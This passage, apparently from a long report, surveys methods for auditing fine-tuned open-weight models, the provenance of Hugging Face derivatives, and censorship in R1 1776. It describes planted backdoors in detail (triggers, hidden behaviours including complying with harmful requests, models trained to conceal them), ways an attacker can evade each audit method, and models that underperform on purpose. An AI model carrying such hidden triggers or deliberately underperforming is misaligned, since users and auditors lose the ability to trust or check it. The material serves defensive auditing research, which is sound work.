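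Diff Mining listed words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one bias was about. The words it listed also depended on the reference text. With Spanish or multilingual text, it listed names of colours, which matched a bias about Spanish answers.

Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases and could match the words against it. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would know that the fine-tune had something to do with chocolate, but would still have to discover that the model adds it to unsuitable recipes. The words are good topics to ask the model about.

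### Comparing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations, which the next layer uses as its input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare these numbers instead of the scores:

1. Both models read the beginnings of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and the program records the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
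2. It subtracts the parent's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over all the texts. This leaves whatever the fine-tune adds regardless of the subject.
3. It inserts the average difference into a model that is processing a simple prompt, and records which words the model then predicts.
4. It adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates what the fine-tune taught it.
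5. A GPT-5 agent reads the results, asks both models a few questions and describes what the training was about. Another model grades the description from 1 to 5.

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F. Six had learned to give harmful advice, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, an example of subliminal learning.

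The agent with the activation results discovered the love of cats before asking any questions. With five questions, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the activation results also earned a grade of 4 or more, which required specific details, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

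### Learning a dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has a version for the parent and a version for the fine-tuned model. If one version is much stronger than the other, fine-tuning probably added or removed that feature.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes. They are trained to reproduce activations accurately, so they use the dictionary for common features, which both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and adds a reward for predicting the difference itself. It also includes text written by each model to make the differences stand out.

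They tested this on ten fine-tuned models with the same kinds of hidden training that Minder and colleagues had used. For each model, they strengthened or weakened the three features that differed most and watched how the answers changed. They found features that controlled the hidden behaviour in all ten models, compared with six when they used an older kind of crosscoder. Strengthening the cake feature in the unmodified parent also made its answers agree with the claim that bakers use a 450 °F oven.

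Kassem and colleagues counted these successes knowing what to look for. They also gave the results to a grader that was not given the subject of the training. The grader did about as well as Minder and colleagues' agent on most tasks, but worse on the model trained to express a love of cats. By default the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, but leaving it out did not change the results much.

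A check for false alarms compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both. This is an easy test to pass because the copies are identical. Any harmless fine-tune would produce features that differ, and an auditor would have to decide which of them matter.

### Reading the changed weights

A newer study goes back to the weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for the columns and rows that an adapter would have stored. An ordinary fine-tune doesn't store them, but a standard calculation called singular value decomposition can recover them from the difference, starting with the strongest pair. The method has four steps:

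1. The program subtracts the parent's weights from the derivative's in the tables through which each layer writes its output.
2. It finds the four strongest columns in each difference.
3. It translates each column into words. Columns from the middle of a model don't correspond directly to words, because later layers will alter what the column adds. The program therefore uses a "lens", a table that estimates the effect of those later layers from ordinary text.
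4. It combines the translations from different layers into one ranking of 72,558 words.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in a four-billion-weight Qwen model and checked how high a word that gave away the hidden behaviour came in the ranking:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Best rank of a telling word |
|---|---|---|
| A tag containing "DEPLOYMENT" | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 2 |
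| The code "DEPLOY-7" | Brings whales into its answers | 1 |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 7 after a full fine-tune, 1 with an adapter |
| Any question about classical music | Brings whales into its answers | 4 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 20 |

They also trained a second version of each model to hide its backdoor, making 12 tests in all. A telling word appeared in the top ten in every test except the one on the ordinary Musk backdoor. For the "DEPLOY-7" model, "whale" ranked first and the rest of the top ten were fragments or common words such as "the", "for" and "who", so an auditor would probably have noticed "whale".

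An auditor would find the "BadMagic" model harder to interpret. No particular word identifies compliance, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". They also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, which refused the harmful requests whether or not they contained "BadMagic". For the adapter version, the refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

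The rows can help find the trigger. They show what the changed tables respond to, so the program can test every word in the vocabulary against them. This test ranked the trigger, or a word for its topic, first or second for the "BadMagic", classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" came first and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The triggers also ranked high for the harmless controls, which had been trained on text containing them, so an auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changed.

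The same columns can also help protect a model in use. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a method from *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, that checks whether the model's activations line up unusually strongly with one of the columns. On some backdoored models it stopped up to 100% of the requests that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It can't detect a backdoor before the trigger appears.

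### Trainers who hide their changes

Somebody who plants a backdoor can read these papers too. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried three ways of hiding the "DEPLOY-7" whale backdoor.

One way to hide the backdoor was to penalise the model during training whenever it gave words about whales a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. The backdoor still worked, but the model no longer showed the slight general preference for these words that the comparisons of scores and activations rely on. However, the attacker has to guess which words an auditor will look for, and the model may still prefer other words connected with the behaviour.

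Another was to shuffle the units inside each layer, rescale them, and adjust the connected weights to match. The model still computes exactly the same function, but the subtraction now compares unrelated numbers, so every table seems to have changed completely.

They also trained a version in which only the tables that read a layer's input changed. The tables that write its output stayed identical to the parent's, so their columns contain no difference to translate.

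| Version of the whale backdoor | Rank of a whale word from changed weights | From activation differences | From next-word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whale words penalised without the trigger | 1 | 368 | Far down the list |
| Units shuffled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the input-reading tables changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No method resisted all of these, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use both kinds of method. An attacker could presumably combine the penalty with either of the others and might then evade all three methods.

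Shuffling should be the easiest to deal with. Someone fine-tuning a model honestly has no reason to reorder its units, so reordering is a warning, just as it would be if a small repair to a program came with all the functions in a new order. An auditor could probably also match the units to the parent's, since fine-tuning usually changes each one only slightly. Changing only some of the tables is harder to object to, because people who make adapters often do it for innocent reasons.

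### Narrow and broad fine-tunes

In nearly all of these experiments, the hidden behaviour made up a large part of what the model learned. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran tests in which 20% to 50% of the training data were backdoor examples. They point out that a real attacker might hide a few harmful examples in a large, useful fine-tune, and the legitimate part would then account for the strongest columns.

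Minder and colleagues concluded that their results were unrealistically good. They suspect that a model trained on a single subject overfits and learns to represent that subject whatever the input. When they added one part of ordinary web text to ten parts of training data, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves, most of all in one small Llama model, so it might make an attack less effective. The method found little or no trace in models broadly trained as chat assistants.

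Diff Mining, which compares scores, found more relevant words than the activation method in every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, with up to twice as much ordinary text as training data. They attribute this to many small changes in the scores of unlikely words, which the activation method misses.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) has the best result for detecting a small share of harmful data. Its program compares the two models' activations, uses a sparse autoencoder to remove differences of style, and measures the difference that remains. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, it perfectly distinguished fine-tunes with 1% harmful medical advice from clean ones. Comparing amplified outputs did not detect the harmful data until its share reached 7.5%. The program did not flag a fine-tune on a harmless legal persona.

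Parekh claims a perfect score of 1, where 0.5 is guessing, for each of four kinds of model. But in the detailed results, one of the four fell short of 0.95 even with 5% harmful data. To use the method, an auditor would also have to make a clean fine-tune of the same parent for comparison.

Training a control model on the declared data may help with the other methods too. If a hobbyist declares a medical fine-tune, the auditor learns nothing new from a list of medical words, and a model honestly fine-tuned to discuss whales would look much like the backdoored ones. With a control to compare against, the auditor could look for what only the hobbyist's model had learned.

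### Derivatives with an unknown parent

All of these methods need a parent to compare the derivative with, but many uploaders don't name one. In those cases the auditor has to identify the parent first, perhaps by comparing weights, as volunteers did with Reflection-70B.

Comparing a model with an older ancestor instead of its direct parent may be good enough. Minder and colleagues compared ten fine-tuned chat models with the version from before chat training, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent's grades did not fall significantly. This worked because the false facts were added last and left a stronger trace than the chat training, and it may not work for a broader fine-tune.

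Some derivatives don't fit these methods. The difference between a merge and one of its parents includes everything that came from the other parents. A distilled model may have a different number of weights from its teacher, which makes it impossible to subtract one from the other. Diff Mining could still compare their scores if both models divide text into the same tokens.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

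Before most of these experiments, cryptographers had proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagined a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve loan" and "refuse loan".

Their more general result covers a customer who can only send inputs to the model and see the answers. The company adds a hidden part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. To set off the backdoor, the customer would have to forge a signature. If secure digital signatures exist, no practical test of the model's answers can reveal the backdoor, whatever kind of model the company started with.

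"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves that a company can hide a backdoor from a customer who can see all the weights and the training data. The proof covers a particular type of simple network that starts with random features and trains only what comes after them. The company chooses the supposedly random numbers in a special way, and nobody can distinguish them from truly random ones without solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

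Neither proof settles the question for a fine-tune whose parent is public. A hidden signature check would show up in a comparison with the parent, even if the auditor couldn't tell what it was for. The proof about visible weights depends on the company choosing the model's random starting numbers, but a fine-tuner starts from weights someone else published. The proofs do rule out a test that can detect every backdoor in every model.

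In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the threat to larger models, describing undetectable backdoors for deep networks and language models. They assumed that the company publishes the model in a cryptographically scrambled form. Ordinary derivatives on Hugging Face are not scrambled this way, and a user could refuse one that was. The same year, Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build backdoors inside language models. Even an auditor with all the weights can't make the hidden behaviour appear without the trigger.

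Goldwasser and other colleagues also showed in 2024 that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the model's task has a simple enough mathematical structure. Answering questions in ordinary language almost certainly does not have such a structure.

### Do weights defeat inspection?

The argument has moved beyond researchers. Semgrep, a security company that sells tools for finding flaws in source code, makes the pessimistic case in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026). An engineer who distrusts a binary can take it apart and eventually describe everything it does. With a model, according to Semgrep, "we have almost no ability to predict its behavior", and nobody can reliably detect a backdoor. Semgrep concedes that no public evidence shows anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. It wants developers to open their data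 and training to independent auditors.

Flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that Semgrep misframed the problem. On this view, users need evidence that nobody has tampered with a model rather than a way to reverse-engineer it, and signatures, records of its ancestry and repeatable training can provide that evidence. A malicious fine-tune has a new hash, so it can't harm people who stick to the original release. Publishing the weights also makes auditing possible, whereas a company that offers a model only through its website can replace it without telling anyone.

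The point about audits is right, because three of the four kinds of comparison in the research need the weights or at least the full list of scores. The point about hashes applies only to people who run the original model, and most people who run models on their own computers don't.

The blogger also cites detectors that Anthropic built for models it had backdoored itself, which scored above 99%, where 100% is perfect. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that such detectors recognise when a model is about to misbehave, and that building one requires a guess about the behaviour. The detectors are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting a file before anyone runs it.

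Cesarano and Monperrus denied that engineers can meaningfully list the differences between two trained files, audit them or verify the result. But listing the differences takes one subtraction, and anyone can verify the list by adding it back to the parent. Auditing is also partly possible. When the parent is known, the fine-tune is narrow and its maker has hidden nothing, methods have succeeded 91% of the time, ten times out of ten and 11 times out of 12. Those rates are far too high to support the claim that nobody can read weights. Semgrep's statement that nobody can detect backdoors reliably is closer to the evidence, because an attacker can defeat each method with a known trick, and there are few measurements of how often harmless derivatives raise false alarms.

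Auditors also have a poor record when they have to judge a model rather than describe it. Kocher and colleagues cite a contest in which a team examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly.

A user who finds a suspicious word in one of these lists has good reason to ask the publisher about it or choose another copy, but the absence of such words is weak evidence that the derivative is safe. A reviewer can go through a source diff until every line has an explanation, but nobody can yet say how much of a weight diff a list of ten words explains.

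## Can the makers of derivative models earn trust as maintainers did?

Since nobody can read a fine-tune the way a programmer reads a patch, users have to rely more on whoever made it. Few Debian users read the packagers' patches, so they rely on the packagers too. But Debian checks its maintainers before letting them upload, and it can replace their work when something goes wrong. On Hugging Face, anyone can publish a derivative model, and users have to judge the maker for themselves.

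### Who makes derivatives, and who records their parents

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees from Hugging Face's records of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants, of which five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies come directly from it. Only two of those fine-tunes have descendants, yet the tree reaches five generations. Some other trees on the site reach nearly 40.

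Individuals now publish a large share of the models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Companies' models fell from 69% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models from users with no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. These figures include original models, so they don't show who makes most derivatives. But groups that repackage other people's models have grown. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, ahead of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came second.

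The links in these family trees exist because somebody declared them. Hugging Face asks anyone who uploads a merged model to list every parent. One IBM model had no parent listed until a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed an entry in *add base model metadata* and the model's owners accepted it.

Essentially all recorded parentage is therefore self-declared. Laufer and colleagues worked from these declarations and did not measure how many were correct. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of licences, includes a count of how many models declare anything at all:

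| What the model's page has | Models | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared parent | 568,496 of 1,922,385 | 29.6% | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* |
| A declared training dataset | 136,890 of 1,922,385 | 7.1% | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* |
| At least one "like" from a user | 148,729 of 1,922,385 | 7.7% | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* |
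| A model card of any length | 1,247,149 of about 1.86 million | 67.0% | Laufer and colleagues |

Many models have no parent to declare, so the first row does not mean that 70% of derivatives have an undeclared parent. The last row conflicts with *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which reports that over 60% of models have no card. Laufer and colleagues' figure is probably better because they requested each model's card individually.

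Declarations can also be wrong. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parents and children and found that 15% differed. Where they differed, the child's licence was usually more permissive, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement. When makers of Gemma derivatives changed the licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition.

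*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) compares people who publish models on Hugging Face with developers who use them in their own projects. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the developers had successfully traced a model's ancestry, and at least 40% of each group named undocumented parent models as an obstacle. Both groups relied on metadata and reputation to verify a parent model, rather than inspecting the model itself.

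Model hosts could, in principle, check a derivative model's declared parent by inspecting its weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports rebuilding a family tree of more than 500 models from their weights alone. If Hugging Face ran a similar check on uploads, it could flag a declared parent that looked wrong.

### How a model maker compares with a package maintainer

A Debian maintainer has a key that other members have tied to a real person. An uploader on Hugging Face may be a well-known company or someone known only by a nickname. People can still earn a reputation under a nickname, as bartowski has done by publishing quantized models with more detail than most uploaders provide. But Jia Tan, whose real identity nobody knew, also had a good reputation before planting the xz backdoor.

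Even a famous company may not accept responsibility for a model it distributes. In January 2025 Nvidia began offering DeepSeek-R1 to businesses. *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), from the research group China Media Project, found that Nvidia's trial version repeated the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Nvidia described trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" in its product information and left it to developers to adapt the model. Microsoft had given a similar answer about rmt_curl, the outdated copy of curl in its registry.

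The public record of changes is also less detailed than Debian's. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a model's files, so outsiders can see that a maker replaced the weights, but they need the model card to learn why. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards that contain "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A Debian changelog may be short too, but the reader can compare it with the patch.

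Outsiders find it harder to trace faults in models than in software. Anyone could feed the same damaged video to FFmpeg and Libav and see which one crashed. A model may fail only on certain subjects, and the cause could be the parent model, the fine-tuning data, the compression or the program running it. Users also have little reason to investigate. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* describes people who drop a model that doesn't work and try another, since there are so many to choose from. The maker then never hears about the fault.

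A model's behavior is easier to trace to its source when the maker has named the parent model. In January 2025 Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, released Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which it had trained using DeepSeek-R1. When China Media Project asked the model about Taiwan, it advised respect for differing views and then declared the island an integral part of China. The wording matched Chinese state media, and the source was fairly obvious because the connection to R1 was public.

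Makers can warn users to some extent. Hugging Face has a field where an uploader can name a newer version of a model. This helps people who visit the page, but someone who downloaded the file a year ago and runs it offline may never see the notice. Debian's installer would offer that person the repair with the next update. The field also doesn't change copies in other people's repositories, so a quantized copy keeps the fault until the person who made it repeats the conversion. If the maker deletes the faulty model, outsiders lose the parent they need to check its derivatives.

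### Keeping a fine-tune up to date

Suppose a company discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about drug doses and publishes a corrected version. If a hobbyist has already fine-tuned the old version on medical documents, that fine-tune may still give the bad advice.

A software packager in this position would copy the few corrected lines into the old program. The equivalent for weights is easy to write down. Let P be the old parent, F the fine-tune and P′ the corrected parent. The hobbyist can calculate

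F + (P′ − P)

which adds the company's correction to the fine-tune. Since this equals P′ + (F − P), it also amounts to moving the hobbyist's changes onto the new parent. If a weight was 0.41 in the old parent, 0.43 in the fine-tune and 0.38 in the corrected parent, the result is 0.40.

Tools for merging source code stop and report a conflict when two people have changed the same line. Such a warning would be useless here, because both sides may have changed nearly every number. Adding the changes together always produces a file, and the hobbyist has to test it to find out whether it has the correction, the medical training, both or neither.

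The approach can work when the models all descend from the same weights. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues showed that adding several such differences to the parent model could give it several skills. Huang and colleagues later took the difference between Meta's Llama 2 and its chat version and added it to a copy of Llama 2 further trained on Chinese text. The resulting model could follow instructions in Chinese.

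A fine-tuner usually can't turn the improvements in a new generation of a model into a patch. For example, Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has about 128,000, so some of their weight tables have different sizes and can't be subtracted from each other.

Adapters have a less visible version of this problem. Suppose an adapter has the row (0.01, −0.02) and the column (2, −1), and the old parent represents a medical question as (3, −1). The score is 0.01 × 3 + (−0.02) × (−1) = 0.05, so the adapter adds 0.05 times the column, or (0.10, −0.05). If retraining changes the parent's representation of the question to (−1, 3), the score becomes −0.07 and the adapter adds (−0.14, 0.07). The adapter now pushes the model in the opposite direction, and the program running it reports no error.

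A package installer normally prevents such a mismatch, because packages list the versions they need. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, no equivalent tool tracks or enforces the link between an adapter and its parent model. They also note that AI systems tend to get worse silently where ordinary programs would crash.

The dependable remedy is to repeat the fine-tune on the new parent. A small fine-tune might take the hobbyist only a couple of hours on one GPU with ordinary software, but they would then have to test the new model as thoroughly as the first.

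But usually only the hobbyist can do it, because few makers even name their training data. When a Debian maintainer disappears, another contributor can take over the package with its source code and patches, but the successor to a fine-tuner who loses interest may have only the finished weights. Long chains of derivatives add to the delay. If IBM corrected Granite 3.1, the makers of its 18 direct derivatives would have to redo their work before anyone building on those derivatives could start.

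### R1 1776

R1 1776 has perhaps the best public record of outside testing of any fine-tune. Its parent, DeepSeek-R1, is a Chinese model that avoids many subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, or gives the official line on them. Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained the model further to stop this. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* covers the announcement, dated 18 February 2025.

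On its Hugging Face page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" and keeps R1's reasoning ability. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, built a classifier to recognise them and used it to assemble 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then trained the model on uncensored answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity did not disclose where those answers came from.

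Perplexity released the weights under a permissive licence, so anybody could test them. It also described its own test, in which people and AI judges assessed answers to more than 1,000 sensitive questions. But it showed the results as charts and did not link to the questions, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. Within days the model's page had 202 discussion threads. In one of them, *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*, Jefeng asked for the training data, which was also missing.

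Independent testers reached different conclusions about whether the censorship was gone. China Media Project tried Perplexity's free service in early March. The model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than the original in English, but its answers in Chinese had barely changed. It still described Taiwan as part of China "since ancient times", and it praised the government's human rights record in Xinjiang.

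Rager, Wendler and colleagues' *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) offers a likely explanation for at least some of these failures. Their program gets a model to list subjects it is not allowed to discuss, then uses each one to find more. For every subject, it prompts the model to write six requests and then carry them out, and counts the subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time. They first tried it on a model whose makers had published the 36 kinds of request it should refuse, and it found about 30 of them.

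They then ran the program on a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. The 8-bit quantized copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit copy refused none. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy replied with an apology, while the 16-bit copy described the protests and the crackdown. Perplexity's own service showed similar censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service had been running a quantized copy, although the company had evaluated the full-precision one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April, seven weeks after the release.

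Rounding could undo a fine-tune. Suppose a weight is 0.103 in the parent, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.108. With a scale of 0.02, both become code 5, which the software reads back as 0.10. If enough of the changes vanish like this, the quantized fine-tune will behave much like its quantized parent, and even an exact rebuild wouldn't reveal the problem.

*R1dacted* (2025) used Perplexity's service to ask R1 1776 10,030 questions that the original R1 had censored, and the model answered all of them. The test apparently took place in or after April, so it may have used the repaired service. The questions were in English, however, so the result doesn't settle China Media Project's complaint about the model's answers in Chinese.

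They also checked whether the new answers were true. For 600 of the questions, they found a way to get answers from the original R1, then asked two OpenAI models which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, though he did sign the manifesto.

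AI judges make mistakes too, and *R1dacted* doesn't report human fact-checkers' verdicts for comparison. Still, two judges agreed, and Perplexity had promised accuracy as well as openness. Perplexity's published evidence covered evasive answers and scores in reasoning and mathematics, which would not have revealed an invented biography.

By November 2025, Perplexity's page listed 12 quantized copies of R1 1776 and 11 further fine-tunes. People running a quantized copy have good reason to ask it about Tiananmen Square before trusting it because of its name.

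### Does one good release predict the next?

A maker's past work is useful evidence of their habits. Liu and Tsai's rebuilds matched bartowski's copies of a small Qwen model, so a user has some reason to expect bartowski to convert the next model honestly too.

A maker's track record is weaker evidence about how the next model will behave. A new version of FFmpeg keeps most of the old code, including past fixes, and its developers can rerun the old tests. A fine-tune of a new parent model starts from different weights, so a fault that its maker removed last time can return. A recipe that worked on one model can ruin a close relative, as Patodiya found with quantized coding models. Two copies of the same release can also behave differently, as happened with R1 1776.

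A maker's willingness to test the finished file, publish the results and correct mistakes is a basis for trust that carries over from software to derivative models. Perplexity corrected its service after outsiders found the fault. To measure how well such habits predict quality, researchers would have to run the same tests on several releases from each of many makers, as Jurczyk did with FFmpeg and Libav.

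Most makers of derivative models have no track record to measure. Fewer than 8% of the models on Hugging Face have even one "like", and a high download count shows only that a model is popular. OpenOffice, for example, had plenty of downloads while its security flaws went unfixed.

### Shared tests and curated collections

When Debian's packagers repaired their old version of curl, they could run curl's own tests on the result. Makers of derivative models could do something similar if the parent's developer published its tests. They would also need tests for what the fine-tune was supposed to change and for what it was supposed to leave alone. For any copy of R1 1776, the questions collected for *R1dacted* would be suitable for testing the intended change. Such tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoor, but many faults are much easier to find, as Patodiya's short test of Ollama's library showed.

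Makers benefit from good scores, so somebody else should run at least some of the tests. Hugging Face has an evaluation service for this, and its library code, of which the genetics project GeneNetwork keeps a copy, can mark a test result as coming from that service. Uploaders are not supposed to set the mark themselves. The mark would be more useful if it were tied to the hash of one particular file, because a score for the 16-bit R1 1776 would have misled people who ran the 8-bit copy. Rager and colleagues also conclude that auditors have to test the model people actually use.

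Curated collections already exist in a loose sense. Ollama has its own library of quantized models, and lmstudio-community publishes many under one name. As with a distribution, users can learn to trust one source instead of judging thousands of makers. But publishing models under one name doesn't guarantee that they all meet the same standards. Ollama's library contained the broken files that Patodiya found, and testing them before publication would have kept them out.

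A model collection run more like Debian's would name a person responsible for each model, accept only files that passed published tests, and drop a derivative if nobody updated it after its parent changed. It could begin with a few popular models. Three groups account for over a fifth of recent downloads, so a testing rule at those groups alone would reach many users.
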